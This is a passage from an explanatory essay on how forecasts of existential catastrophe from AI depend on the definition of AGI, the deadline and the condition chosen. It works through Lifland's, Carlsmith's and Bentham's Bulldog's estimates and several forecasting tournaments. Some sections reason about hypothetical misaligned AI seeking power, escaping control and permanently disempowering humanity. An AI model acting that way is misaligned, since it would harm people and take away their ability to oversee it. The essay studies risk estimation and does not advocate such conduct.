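The futures excluded by the condition "given AGI" depend on how AGI is defined. Beckstead asked readers to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and counted AI as AGI if it transformed the world as profoundly as that. Open Philanthropy defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost. If a laboratory built such a system and its government locked it away, AGI would have arrived under Open Philanthropy's definition but probably not under Beckstead's. Open Philanthropy also welcomed contest essays about related concepts such as transformative AI and human-level AI, so the entries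 did not all have to use the same condition.

Other definitions are much easier to meet. A critic commenting on *AI risk timelines: 10% chance by year X should be the headline* objected that a system could pass the test for "weak AGI" on the forecasting site Metaculus without being dangerous. By the critic's account, the system has to pass a version of the Turing test, match people on a set of language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam, and finish an old video game within 100 hours of play. In general, the harder the test, the higher the estimate of catastrophe given AGI, because a hard test excludes the futures in which AI stays weak. An easy test includes most of those futures, so the conditional estimate stays close to the unconditional one.

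Beckstead's definition also has an unusual clause, under which AI that causes human extinction, or drastically limits humanity's potential, automatically counts as AGI. A catastrophe can therefore satisfy the condition on which its own probability is estimated. Suppose that AI capable of every job arrives by 2070 in 50 out of 100 possible futures, and that in seven of those 50 people lose control of it, with catastrophic results. The probability of catastrophe given AGI is then 14%. Suppose also that in two more futures a narrower system, unable to do most jobs, escapes control and destroys humanity. A strict definition would exclude those two futures, but Beckstead's counts them as both AGI and catastrophes, which raises the figure to nine out of 52, or about 17%.

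A paraphrase can also replace superintelligence with AGI as the condition. In a paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares "maintain that if anyone builds AGI, everyone dies", but their book makes this claim about superintelligence. Bostrom explains that he does not define either term precisely because his argument does not depend on precise definitions, so the swap may be harmless for his purposes. It matters more for an estimate of risk, because someone who doubts that AGI would lead to superintelligence could think the book's claim nearly certain and Bostrom's version quite unlikely.

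### Early AGI and late AGI

Lifland started his thread because, as far as he knew, no survey had covered how AI risk depends on when AGI arrives. His own risk estimates were steadily lower for later arrival dates.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of this | Existential catastrophe from AI, if so |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
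| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Averaging the first two rows, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 61% for "given AGI by 2030". For "given AGI by 2070", the result must be between about 50% and 54%, depending on how much of the last row falls in the 2060s. He could consistently state both, although someone who saw only the numbers might think he had changed his mind.

Lifland's main reason was that a later date leaves more years for hard technical work and for training people to do it. He thought such work would likely be a large part of the explanation if humanity succeeds. He was less sure that more time would improve cooperation between governments and companies. A longer wait would probably bring more warning shots, meaning frightening accidents that stop short of catastrophe, but it might also make the leading developers more hostile to each other. He also gave a one-in-ten chance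 that alignment would be fairly easy, in which case the date would hardly matter.

Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) shows an existential risk of 50% if AGI arrives before 2030, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059 and 15% for the rest of the century, a much steeper fall than Lifland's. The figures appear under the heading "My Prediction", so they may not be the median forecast of the site's users.

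The arrival date can also change what a person expects AGI to be. Ann, in the earlier example, is sure that language models will never amount to AGI. If she learned that AGI had arrived by 2030, she would have to accept that she had probably been wrong, since AGI that early would almost certainly be a language model or something close to it. She fears some other kind of machine, which she thinks would be close to uncontrollable. If she also thinks that language models are fairly easy to control, her estimate given AGI by 2030 could be lower than her estimate given AGI by 2070, the opposite of Lifland's pattern.

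### Learning that AGI has arrived and making it arrive

Lifland puts the risk at 60% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s and 50% if it arrives between 2040 and 2060. These are the estimates he would give on learning when AGI had arrived, not estimates of the effect of changing that date, so they don't show that a twenty-year delay would cut the risk by ten percentage points.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses vitamin D to illustrate the difference between learning that something is true and making it true. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, so learning that a stranger has high levels lowers our estimate of her risk of death. Giving her vitamin D pills would lower her actual risk much less, because people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomized trials suggest that the pills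 reduce the risk of death a little, if at all. Statisticians write the chance of $C$ after learning $B$ as $P(C \mid B)$, and the chance of $C$ after bringing $B$ about as $P(C \mid do(B))$.

Prediction markets have the same problem. In such a market people bet on an event, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In a conditional market, the bets are cancelled unless some other event happens first. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gave the example of a market on the war in Ukraine that used points instead of money. It put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone, and its prices implied about 5% if NATO did not. The no-fly zone might cause the launch by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into combat. But the declaration might also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought and would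 take other dangerous steps. Either explanation would fit the prices. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made the general point that such markets give probabilities without showing causes.

The arrival of AGI would reveal things too. Suppose that rival governments race each other in half of all futures. In those, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. In the other half the governments cooperate, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, and the risk if it does is 5%. A forecaster who learns that AGI arrived by 2040 should infer that there was probably a race:

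$$P(C \mid \text{AGI}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 25\%.$$

If somebody made AGI arrive by 2040 whatever the governments were doing, and this did not itself start a race, the arrival would no longer be evidence of one:

$$P(C \mid do(\text{AGI})) = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 17.5\%.$$

The gap can also go the other way. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* describes a bent coin that seems to have a 40% chance of landing heads. A machine scans the coin and allows the flip only if the scan shows that heads is more likely than tails. Given that the flip happens, the chance of heads is above 50%, even though the coin hasn't changed. AGI would resemble this coin if developers tended to hold back until they knew how to align it. Suppose they solve alignment in 40% of futures and build AGI in 90% of those, with a 2% risk of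 catastrophe. In the other 60% of futures, they build it 30% of the time, with a 50% risk. Learning that they had built AGI would put the risk at 18%, because it would suggest that they had solved alignment. If they were made to build it whether or not they had solved alignment, the risk would be about 31%.

Robin Hanson, the economist who devised futarchy, a scheme for making decisions by conditional markets, noted in 2013 that a decision can reveal what the decision-makers know. Critics still dispute how much this matters in practice. One commenter on *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argued that prices are distorted mainly for options unlikely to be chosen, so the market can still pick the best one. That defence depends on traders having money at stake in a choice they can affect. A researcher who tells a journalist her P(doom) given AGI is not in that position, and her figure may mix the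 effects of AGI with what its arrival would reveal.

A conditional estimate can be useful even if it doesn't measure the effect of the condition. An event can be informative without being a cause, as a smoke alarm is evidence of a fire. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked experts to devise forecasting questions about AI risk and measured how informative the questions were. But someone choosing whether to build AGI, delay it or ban it needs to know how each choice would change the risk, which is why Yudkowsky has asked for "action-conditional" estimates.

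When the condition comes before the outcome, as "AGI by 2030" usually does, the outcome can't cause the condition, but hidden causes can still affect both. Dynomight's surest remedy is to choose the action at random, at least some of the time, so that the choice reveals nothing about those causes. Nobody can do this with AGI, so an estimate of what building it would cause has to rest on an argument about how the harm would come about.

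## Converting between conditional and unconditional figures

Converting a probability of catastrophe given AGI into an unconditional one requires the probability that AGI arrives. In Nadia's example from the last section, AGI arrives in 80 of her 100 futures and AI causes a catastrophe in 25% of those 80, so her unconditional probability is 25% of 80%, or 20%. Multiplying works here because all her catastrophes follow AGI and she sets no deadline. Many published figures fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and multiplying them anyway gives an estimate that nobody has made.

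### The law of total probability

The full calculation goes through the years one at a time. For each year up to some date, take the chance that AGI arrives in that year and multiply it by the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by the date, given that AGI arrived then. Add up the results, then add the risk from futures in which AGI has not arrived by the date. In symbols, for a date $T$,

$$P(C_T)=\sum_{t\le T}P(A_t)\,P(C_T\mid A_t)+P(N_T)\,P(C_T\mid N_T).$$

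Here $C_T$ means that AI causes an existential catastrophe by $T$, $A_t$ that AGI arrives in year $t$, and $N_T$ that AGI has not arrived by $T$. The sum follows from the law of total probability. Every possible future has either one arrival year or none, so the sum counts each catastrophe once.

Lifland's table of AGI arrival dates can be used to convert conditional risks into an overall estimate with no deadline. Multiplying each arrival probability by the matching risk gives 0.65, 4.8, 15.4, 12.5 and 17.1 percentage points, which add up to about 50%, the overall estimate he stated. He gave no probability to futures without AGI, so they add nothing to the total.

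Few people publish a table like his. Usually they give one risk for all arrival dates up to $T$, which is an average of the yearly risks, weighted by how likely each year is. The sum over years then collapses into a single product. If AI can't cause an existential catastrophe without AGI, the part for futures without AGI is zero, and the law shrinks to a simple rule:

$$P(C_T)=P(\text{AGI by }T)\times P(C_T\mid\text{AGI by }T).$$

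Dividing the unconditional figure by the probability that AGI arrives gives the conditional figure. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 6% and the chance of AGI by then at 60% is committed to a 10% risk given AGI by 2100.

The law of total probability works for any condition. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models whether rival states would keep to an agreement on AI, which requires an estimate of the risk of catastrophe if states do not coordinate. The available survey answers gave an overall risk, which already allows for the possibility of coordination. The paper infers that the risk without coordination would presumably be higher. How much higher depends on the chance of coordination and the risk with coordination. If the overall risk is 10%, the chance of coordination is 30%, and the risk with coordination is 3%, then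 futures with coordination contribute 0.9 percentage points to the overall risk. The other 9.1 points come from the 70% of futures without coordination, so the risk in those futures is 13%.

### Where the simple rule fails

Multiplying the chance of AGI by the risk of catastrophe given AGI leaves out the risk from AI that falls short of AGI. This omission matters most when AGI is unlikely by the chosen date. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and puts the risk of catastrophe by then at 10% if it arrives and 1% if it does not, perhaps from an engineered pandemic. The simple rule gives 1%, but the law of total probability gives 1.9%, so the rule omits almost half the risk. For 2100, with an 80% chance of AGI and the same conditional risks, the rule gives 8% and the law gives 8.2%.

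Combining estimates with mismatched dates is a more common mistake. Beckstead estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe from loss of control given AGI by 2070, and a 60% chance of AGI by 2100. Multiplying them gives 9%, but this is not the risk of catastrophe by 2100, because the 15% has no deadline for the catastrophe. The 9% is at best the chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and people lose control of it at some later time, with catastrophic results. Even that assumes that AGI in the 2080s would be as dangerous as AGI in the 2050s.

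The rule also doesn't work directly for estimates whose time window starts when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives in 2048, a catastrophe "within ten years of AGI" may happen as late as 2058. Multiplying the ten-year risk by the chance of AGI by 2050 therefore counts some catastrophes that happen after 2050, so the product is only an upper bound on the risk by 2050.

### Two forecasters whose order reverses

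The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides realistic arrival dates from a survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, conducted between 20 April and 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

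Their test for AGI requires a system to be commercially available, to cost at most five times as much as the human labour, and to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. A secret military system would not qualify, however capable it was, so anyone using these dates also needs to estimate the risk from AI that fails the test.

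Farah adopts the experts' numbers. She gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. She puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within ten years of AGI at 20%, whenever AGI arrives. Oskar is sure AGI will arrive by 2040, and he puts the same ten-year risk at 10%. Both think AI is harmless before AGI and that the danger is over once the ten years have passed.

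| | Within ten years of AGI, given AGI | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 20% | at most 8% | just under 16% |
| Oskar | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Oskar's figures never change, because all the years he considers dangerous are over by 2050. Farah's 8% is 20% of 40%. It is the upper limit on her figure for 2050, because if AGI arrived in the late 2040s, some of the dangerous years would come after 2050. The lower limit is 4%, or 20% of 20%, because she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, early enough for all ten dangerous years to fall before 2050. If she spreads arrival dates evenly between the experts' years, and the risk evenly over the ten years, her figure for 2050 is about 6%.

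Farah therefore sounds more optimistic than Oskar if a journalist asks about 2050, and more pessimistic if the journalist asks about 2100, though neither has changed their mind. On the even spread, their figures are equal at one point in the early 2060s. Farah thinks AGI is twice as dangerous as Oskar does, but her figure for 2050 is lower because she is much less sure that AGI will have arrived by then.

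The multiplication is exact for Farah, who gave both numbers. It is only approximate for the panel, because possibly no member gave both 80% and 2050, and multiplying medians does not generally produce the median of the products. For example, three people might judge an event that needs two steps. The first gives the steps 100% and 20%, the second gives 20% and 100%, and the third gives 20% and 20%. The median for each step is 20%, and multiplying these gives 4%. But the three people's own overall figures are 20%, 20% and 4%, which have a median of 20%. The experts' "40% by 2050" is therefore a reasonable working estimate, though the survey did not report it.

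### Carlsmith's six steps

Some people publish the parts of an estimate along with the total, so readers can remove or add a condition. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, divides the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps hold. In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same steps to a group of superforecasters, who could revise their answers until May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares their median answers with his own.

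| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
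| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| The six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall figure | about 5% | 1% |

The figures here are from Carlsmith's original 2021 report, and he has since revised his view. Removing the first step, timing, gives a risk of about 8% if such systems become feasible by 2070. This still includes a one-in-five chance that people have no strong incentive to build them, so it is not the risk given that somebody does. Assuming the incentive as well raises the figure to about 10%.

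Even the 8% figure counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070. If the systems became feasible in 2066, a catastrophe would have to follow within four years to count. The probability without that deadline would be higher, but the six steps don't give enough information to calculate it. In comments on a draft, Carlsmith put his range for the 2070 figure at 0.1% to 40% and said that estimates above 10% fell within it, especially without the restriction to 2070.

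The superforecasters' column shows the problem with medians in real data. The product of their six medians is 0.2%, but the median of their overall answers is 1%, the same fivefold gap as in the invented example. They gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three steps, including whether powerful systems would become feasible by 2070, so their lower total comes entirely from the last three steps and not from differences over timing. Carlsmith considers one of the last three, whether a permanent loss of human power counts as an existential catastrophe, largely a question of ethics. The definition used here does count it, and dropping that step would raise the product of the superforecasters' medians from 0.2% to about 0.5%.

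The superforecasters also gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control would end or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these gives roughly 2.4%, which does not contradict their 1% estimate, since the later deadline adds 130 years in which a catastrophe could happen. A reader who mistook the table's 80% for the probability of AGI would get 4.8%, but the 80% is for systems that meet a different definition. Carlsmith remarks that the 40% and 80% estimates are technically compatible, though it is unclear whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

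### Ord's one in ten and four layers of safety

An unconditional figure quoted alone can't be split into the probability of AGI and the risk given AGI. Carlsmith cites Ord's 2020 estimate of existential risk from AI as 10% by 2100. If Ord thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by then, and that AI short of AGI posed no existential risk, his figure given AGI would be 20%. With the 2026 expert panel's 80% chance of AGI, it would be 12.5%. A reader who assumed 50% would therefore think Ord more worried about AGI than a reader who assumed 80%.

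In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by considering four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers may stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does emerge, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Destruction requires all four to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. They compare this to tossing four biased coins in turn, where a single head means humanity survives.

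The estimates cover a window of a few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. This is slightly narrower than existential catastrophe because it leaves out a future in which AI merely holds political power. The paper calculates the total probability of destruction for several imaginary people. The first two layers together determine the chance that extremely powerful AI emerges, and the last two determine the chance of destruction if it does, so each total is the product of these two probabilities.

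| Imaginary person | Extremely powerful AI emerges | It destroys humanity, if so | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan is most confident that AI's goals will turn out well, while the cultural plateau fan is most confident in a ban. They roughly agree on how likely extremely powerful AI is, though the cultural plateau fan thinks it slightly less likely. Nearly all of their disagreement is about what happens afterwards.

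Cappelen and colleagues define extremely powerful AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. By this definition, no weaker AI can destroy humanity, so the simple rule holds exactly here. But the definition also makes the condition hard to recognise. Millions of human-level systems running the economy and the armed forces might meet it without any superintelligence, so "given extremely powerful AI" need not mean the same as "given AGI" or "given superintelligence".

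Cappelen and colleagues also apply the rule in reverse. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that technical limits or a ban will hold for those thousands of years. Extremely powerful AI then has a 20% chance of emerging, and to keep the total risk under 5% the reader must give humanity more than a 75% chance of surviving if it does. They take such cases to show that a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Their arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the reader accepting probabilities of that size at each layer. Somebody who gave the plateaus a 95% chance of holding could keep the risk to 5% or less without any confidence in alignment. The results are very sensitive to these probabilities. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, though their estimates differ only by a factor of nine on each layer.

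### When the condition hardly matters

Assuming that people build superintelligence changes some estimates very little. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 and put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a reply and checked with the blogger what each step of the estimate meant.

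Bentham's Bulldog gave a 10% chance that people never build AI capable of seizing power. If they do, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe, and, failing that, a 70% chance that other alignment methods do. If those fail too, he gave a 60% chance that AI shows its intentions in a near miss and people shut it down, and finally a 20% chance that it is unable to defeat humanity. The chance that everything goes wrong is

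$$0.9\times0.3\times0.3\times0.4\times0.8\approx 2.6\%.$$

If we assume that people build superintelligence, we remove the 0.9 and the figure becomes about 2.9%. The change is small because he was already 90% sure that they would, over a period that he told Harms ran to "the very distant future". He therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares almost entirely about how dangerous superintelligence is, rather than whether people will build it. Farah's figure for 2050 would change far more, because she thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by then.

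His 2.9% includes the chance that people stop after a near miss. If they build it and never shut it down, the risk is $0.3\times0.3\times0.8$, or about 7%. Harms objects to counting a possible halt as a reason for a low P(doom). His employer's greatest hope is that a global ban will buy time for alignment research, and he thinks that "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" shows why a single number is a bad summary. However, a plain forecast of what will happen should include the possibility of a halt.

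The 2.6% also covers only misaligned AI. Harms notes that Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI at about 8%. If the two don't overlap, the total for existential catastrophe from AI is about 11%. Including misuse therefore roughly quadruples the estimate, while assuming that AI gets built changes it by about a tenth.

### Multiplying many steps

Harms mainly objects to the method. Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple stage fallacy" when people make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. In Harms' summary, the fallacy has three sources. People don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also give every step a middling probability, so the product approaches zero as the list grows.

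Bentham's Bulldog answered that each of his probabilities does assume that the earlier safeguards have failed. Harms objects that writing "given the earlier steps" does not ensure that the number reflects them. If ordinary training and every other alignment method have failed, alignment is probably very hard and warnings are probably hard to read, so a 60% chance of noticing in time may be too generous. To show that steps can also mislead in the other direction, Harms imagines someone who treats a hazard rate as a neutral starting point and gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, only because 99% sounds reasonable. That implies a 63% chance of doom over the century.

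Carlsmith met the same objection when he published his draft. One commenter noted that 5% by 2070 amounts to 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by then, and thought this far too confident. Carlsmith agreed that long chains raise questions, but replied that a single number can hide how many things must go wrong. He also looked for routes to catastrophe that his steps missed, such as people deploying a misaligned system by accident or building one out of scientific curiosity. He doubted that such cases made up more than about half the risk, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for them.

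The dispute is over how well people estimate conditional probabilities in worlds they have never seen, so arithmetic can't settle it. Estimating the total probability directly, as well as through the steps, is a useful check. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters to do this and to say which way the two answers differed. A person whose direct answer is 10% and whose steps multiply to 1% knows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which.

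Multiplying the probabilities of successive events works only if each probability is conditional on all the events before it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives three conditional probabilities for different existential outcomes. A reader can't generally multiply them to get the chance of such an outcome, because the paper does not assume that the outcomes are independent. One cause, such as a breakdown of government, could make all three more likely.

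### Checking one person's figures

Comparing two estimates from the same person can also show whether they are consistent and what else they imply. For example, a person's estimate of the risk by 2050 cannot consistently exceed their estimate of the risk over all time. Someone who gives a 25% chance to AGI by 2040 and a 30% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2040 must attribute at least 5 percentage points of the catastrophe risk to AI short of AGI.

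Other combinations are possible but have surprising implications. According to a listener's comment on LessWrong, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, told the podcast *Doom Debates* that his P(doom) was about 12% and that he put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. At least three quarters of his risk then falls before 2050, and the share is higher if he counts some catastrophes short of extinction. The listener thought this share was far too high. The listener's own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, so extinction by that date makes up only a sixth of his total.

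Whether Buterin's two figures fit together depends on when he expects AGI. If he expects it around 2030 and thinks the first years are the most dangerous, it is unsurprising that three quarters of his total risk falls before 2050. If he used the 2026 panel's dates, the 9% risk by 2050 would have to come from the 40% of futures in which AGI arrives by then, which implies a 22.5% risk in those futures. Only three percentage points would be left for all later risk, so the 40% of futures in which AGI arrives between 2050 and 2100 would carry a risk of at most 7.5%, a third of the 22.5%. He might believe that, since a later arrival leaves more time to prepare, but the drop is far steeper than Lifland's.

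### When timelines move

A person's unconditional figure can rise because they expect AGI sooner, even if they think AI is no more dangerous than before. Forecasts of AI progress change often. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecasting group AI Futures had moved its dates slightly earlier. The group's original model forecasts the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone may come well before AGI, so its date can't replace AGI's arrival date in the formula, but news of this kind leads people to revise their arrival dates too.

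Suppose such news raises Farah's probability of AGI by 2050 from 40% to 60%. She keeps her 80% for AGI by 2100 and her 20% risk of catastrophe within ten years of AGI. Her ceiling for 2050 rises from 8% to 12%, while her figure for 2100 stays just under 16% and her figure given AGI does not change. It would be accurate to report that her P(doom) for 2050 had risen by half, but most readers would wrongly conclude that she had become more afraid of AI.

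If she had raised the ten-year risk from 20% to 30% and left her dates unchanged, her ceiling for 2050 would also have risen to 12%, but her figure for 2100 would have risen by half, to just under 24%. A reader can therefore tell which kind of change has happened by comparing the figures for the two dates or by asking for the figure given AGI.

The separation is not always clean, because AGI's arrival date is also evidence about what kind of AGI it is and how ready the world is. Lifland puts the risk higher if AGI arrives early. If he moved to a 30% chance of AGI before 2030 (where he puts the risk at 60%), 40% in the 2030s, 20% between 2040 and 2060 and 10% later, his estimate with no deadline would rise from about 50% to about 54%. That is a small rise for such a large shift in dates, but an estimate with a 2040 deadline would rise far more.

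Time passing without AGI has the opposite effect. If 2050 passes without AGI and Farah learns nothing else, she has to rule out the futures in which it arrived by then. The 40 points she gave to arrival between 2050 and 2100 are now 40 out of a remaining 60, so her chance of AGI by 2100 falls from 80% to 67%, and her risk by 2100 falls from nearly 16% to about 13%. If AGI arrives instead, her unconditional figure for the next ten years becomes the 20% she had given all along as her conditional figure.

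## What happens when the same people are asked about different windows and conditions

The invented forecasters Clara, Daniel and Farah never contradict themselves, but real forecasters might. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people, or at least people from the same group, several versions of the question and see how much the answers change with the window or condition.

### Three deadlines in one tournament

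From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various disasters. They argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and could revise their forecasts until the end of October. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or to cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the medians.

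| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29) | Experts' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

This outcome is narrower than existential catastrophe, because it leaves out futures in which billions of people survive but lose control for good.

Both groups' estimates depended on the deadline. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is 3,800 times their figure for 2030, and the experts' is 150 times theirs. Unlike Clara, neither group expected the same danger every year. If the yearly risk were constant and added up to 0.38% by 2100, it would reach about 0.04% by 2030, 400 times the superforecasters' figure. For the experts, the same calculation gives about 0.3% by 2030, 16 times their figure.

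After 2030 the two groups' estimates diverge. The experts' estimates rise by about 0.054 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.038 points a year after that. The superforecasters' estimates rise by 0.0015 points a year until 2050 and then nearly five times as fast. So the experts seem to have expected the most dangerous years before the middle of the century, and the superforecasters after it. The experts also expected AGI sooner, which would produce this pattern. Since these are medians, the yearly rates are only a rough guide to what any one person believed.

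The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100, though the gap grows from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. The pattern is similar for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, where the experts' figure is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 (0.35% against 0.01%) and about six times for 2100 (12% against 2.13%). Part of the disagreement at the early dates is therefore about when the danger will come, and that part matters less as the window gets longer. The remaining disagreement at 2100 could be about how dangerous AI is, or about dangers that the superforecasters expect after 2100.

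Because the institute could not reward accuracy in the same way at every date, it used "reciprocal scoring" for years after 2030. Forecasters also predicted what the other participants would say and scored well if they got that right. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave 0.088% for extinction by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, and their median was 0.24%, against 3% for all the AI experts. People who are good at predicting others' forecasts may also be good at predicting the future, but Hadshar notes that nobody has established this for forecasts decades ahead.

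Results so far have done little to settle the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. The extinction question for 2030 will hardly help, because both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive. If a reader thinks the superforecasters and the experts equally likely to be right about it, and 2030 ends without an extinction, her confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 50.005%. The forecasts for 2100 could show which group is more accurate, but not for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe this slow feedback as one reason why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited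 to existential risk.

The institute's newer panel, the source of the 2026 arrival dates for AGI used earlier, has also estimated the chance of a much smaller harm by a single deadline. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its members were asked between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters' high estimate makes it hard to attribute the low extinction figures of 2022 to a general belief among superforecasters that AI will do little harm by 2050, though the two panels were four years apart and may not have the same members.

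### Assuming AGI by 2070

The tournament had no conditional question about extinction from AI, but a follow-up survey from November 2022 to February 2023 did. The institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200 if AGI arose by 2070. It defined AGI much as Beckstead had. It also asked the same questions about "transformative AI", by which it meant only that world output in some year would exceed its previous peak by more than 15%.

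| Median answer | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The first row comes from the tournament but covers only people who also answered the follow-up, which is why its figures are lower than the 0.38% for all superforecasters and 3% for all experts. Comparing the follow-up's 1% with the full tournament's 0.38% would make it look as if assuming AGI had raised the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 2.6. Among the people who answered both, the superforecasters' estimate rose by a factor of 4.4 and the experts' estimate tripled.

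Assuming AGI may not explain these increases. Hadshar warns that the follow-up did not define extinction, whereas the tournament had counted any fall in the population below 5,000 people. A bigger problem is that the follow-up question, as she quotes it, did not require AI to be the cause. In the tournament, the median superforecaster had put extinction by 2100 from all causes at 1%, the same figure they later gave on the assumption of AGI. If they read the new question literally, assuming AGI made no difference to their median estimate. Most of them probably took it to be about AI, since it opened with AGI, but we can't tell from the estimates how many did. OpenAI also released ChatGPT while the follow-up was open, so some people may have changed their minds about AI since the tournament closed.

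Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because they put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrives by 2070 and at 0.225% overall. The experts' maximum is 33%. Good Judgment surveyed a separate group of superforecasters about Carlsmith's argument, and they gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance. The tournament's superforecasters may have expected AGI much later, or their 1% may include other causes of extinction, in which case the 22.5% maximum does not apply.

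Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200, with AGI still assumed by 2070, tripled the superforecasters' figure but raised the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The experts, like Daniel, put nearly all the risk in the first decades after AGI. The superforecasters put two-thirds of it after 2100, at least 30 years after AGI, which looks more like a danger that accumulates. The experts gave a larger increase, from 3% to 5%, when the condition was transformative AI. With only 23 experts answering in round numbers, that difference might come from two or three people.

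### Concerned and sceptical forecasters over a thousand years

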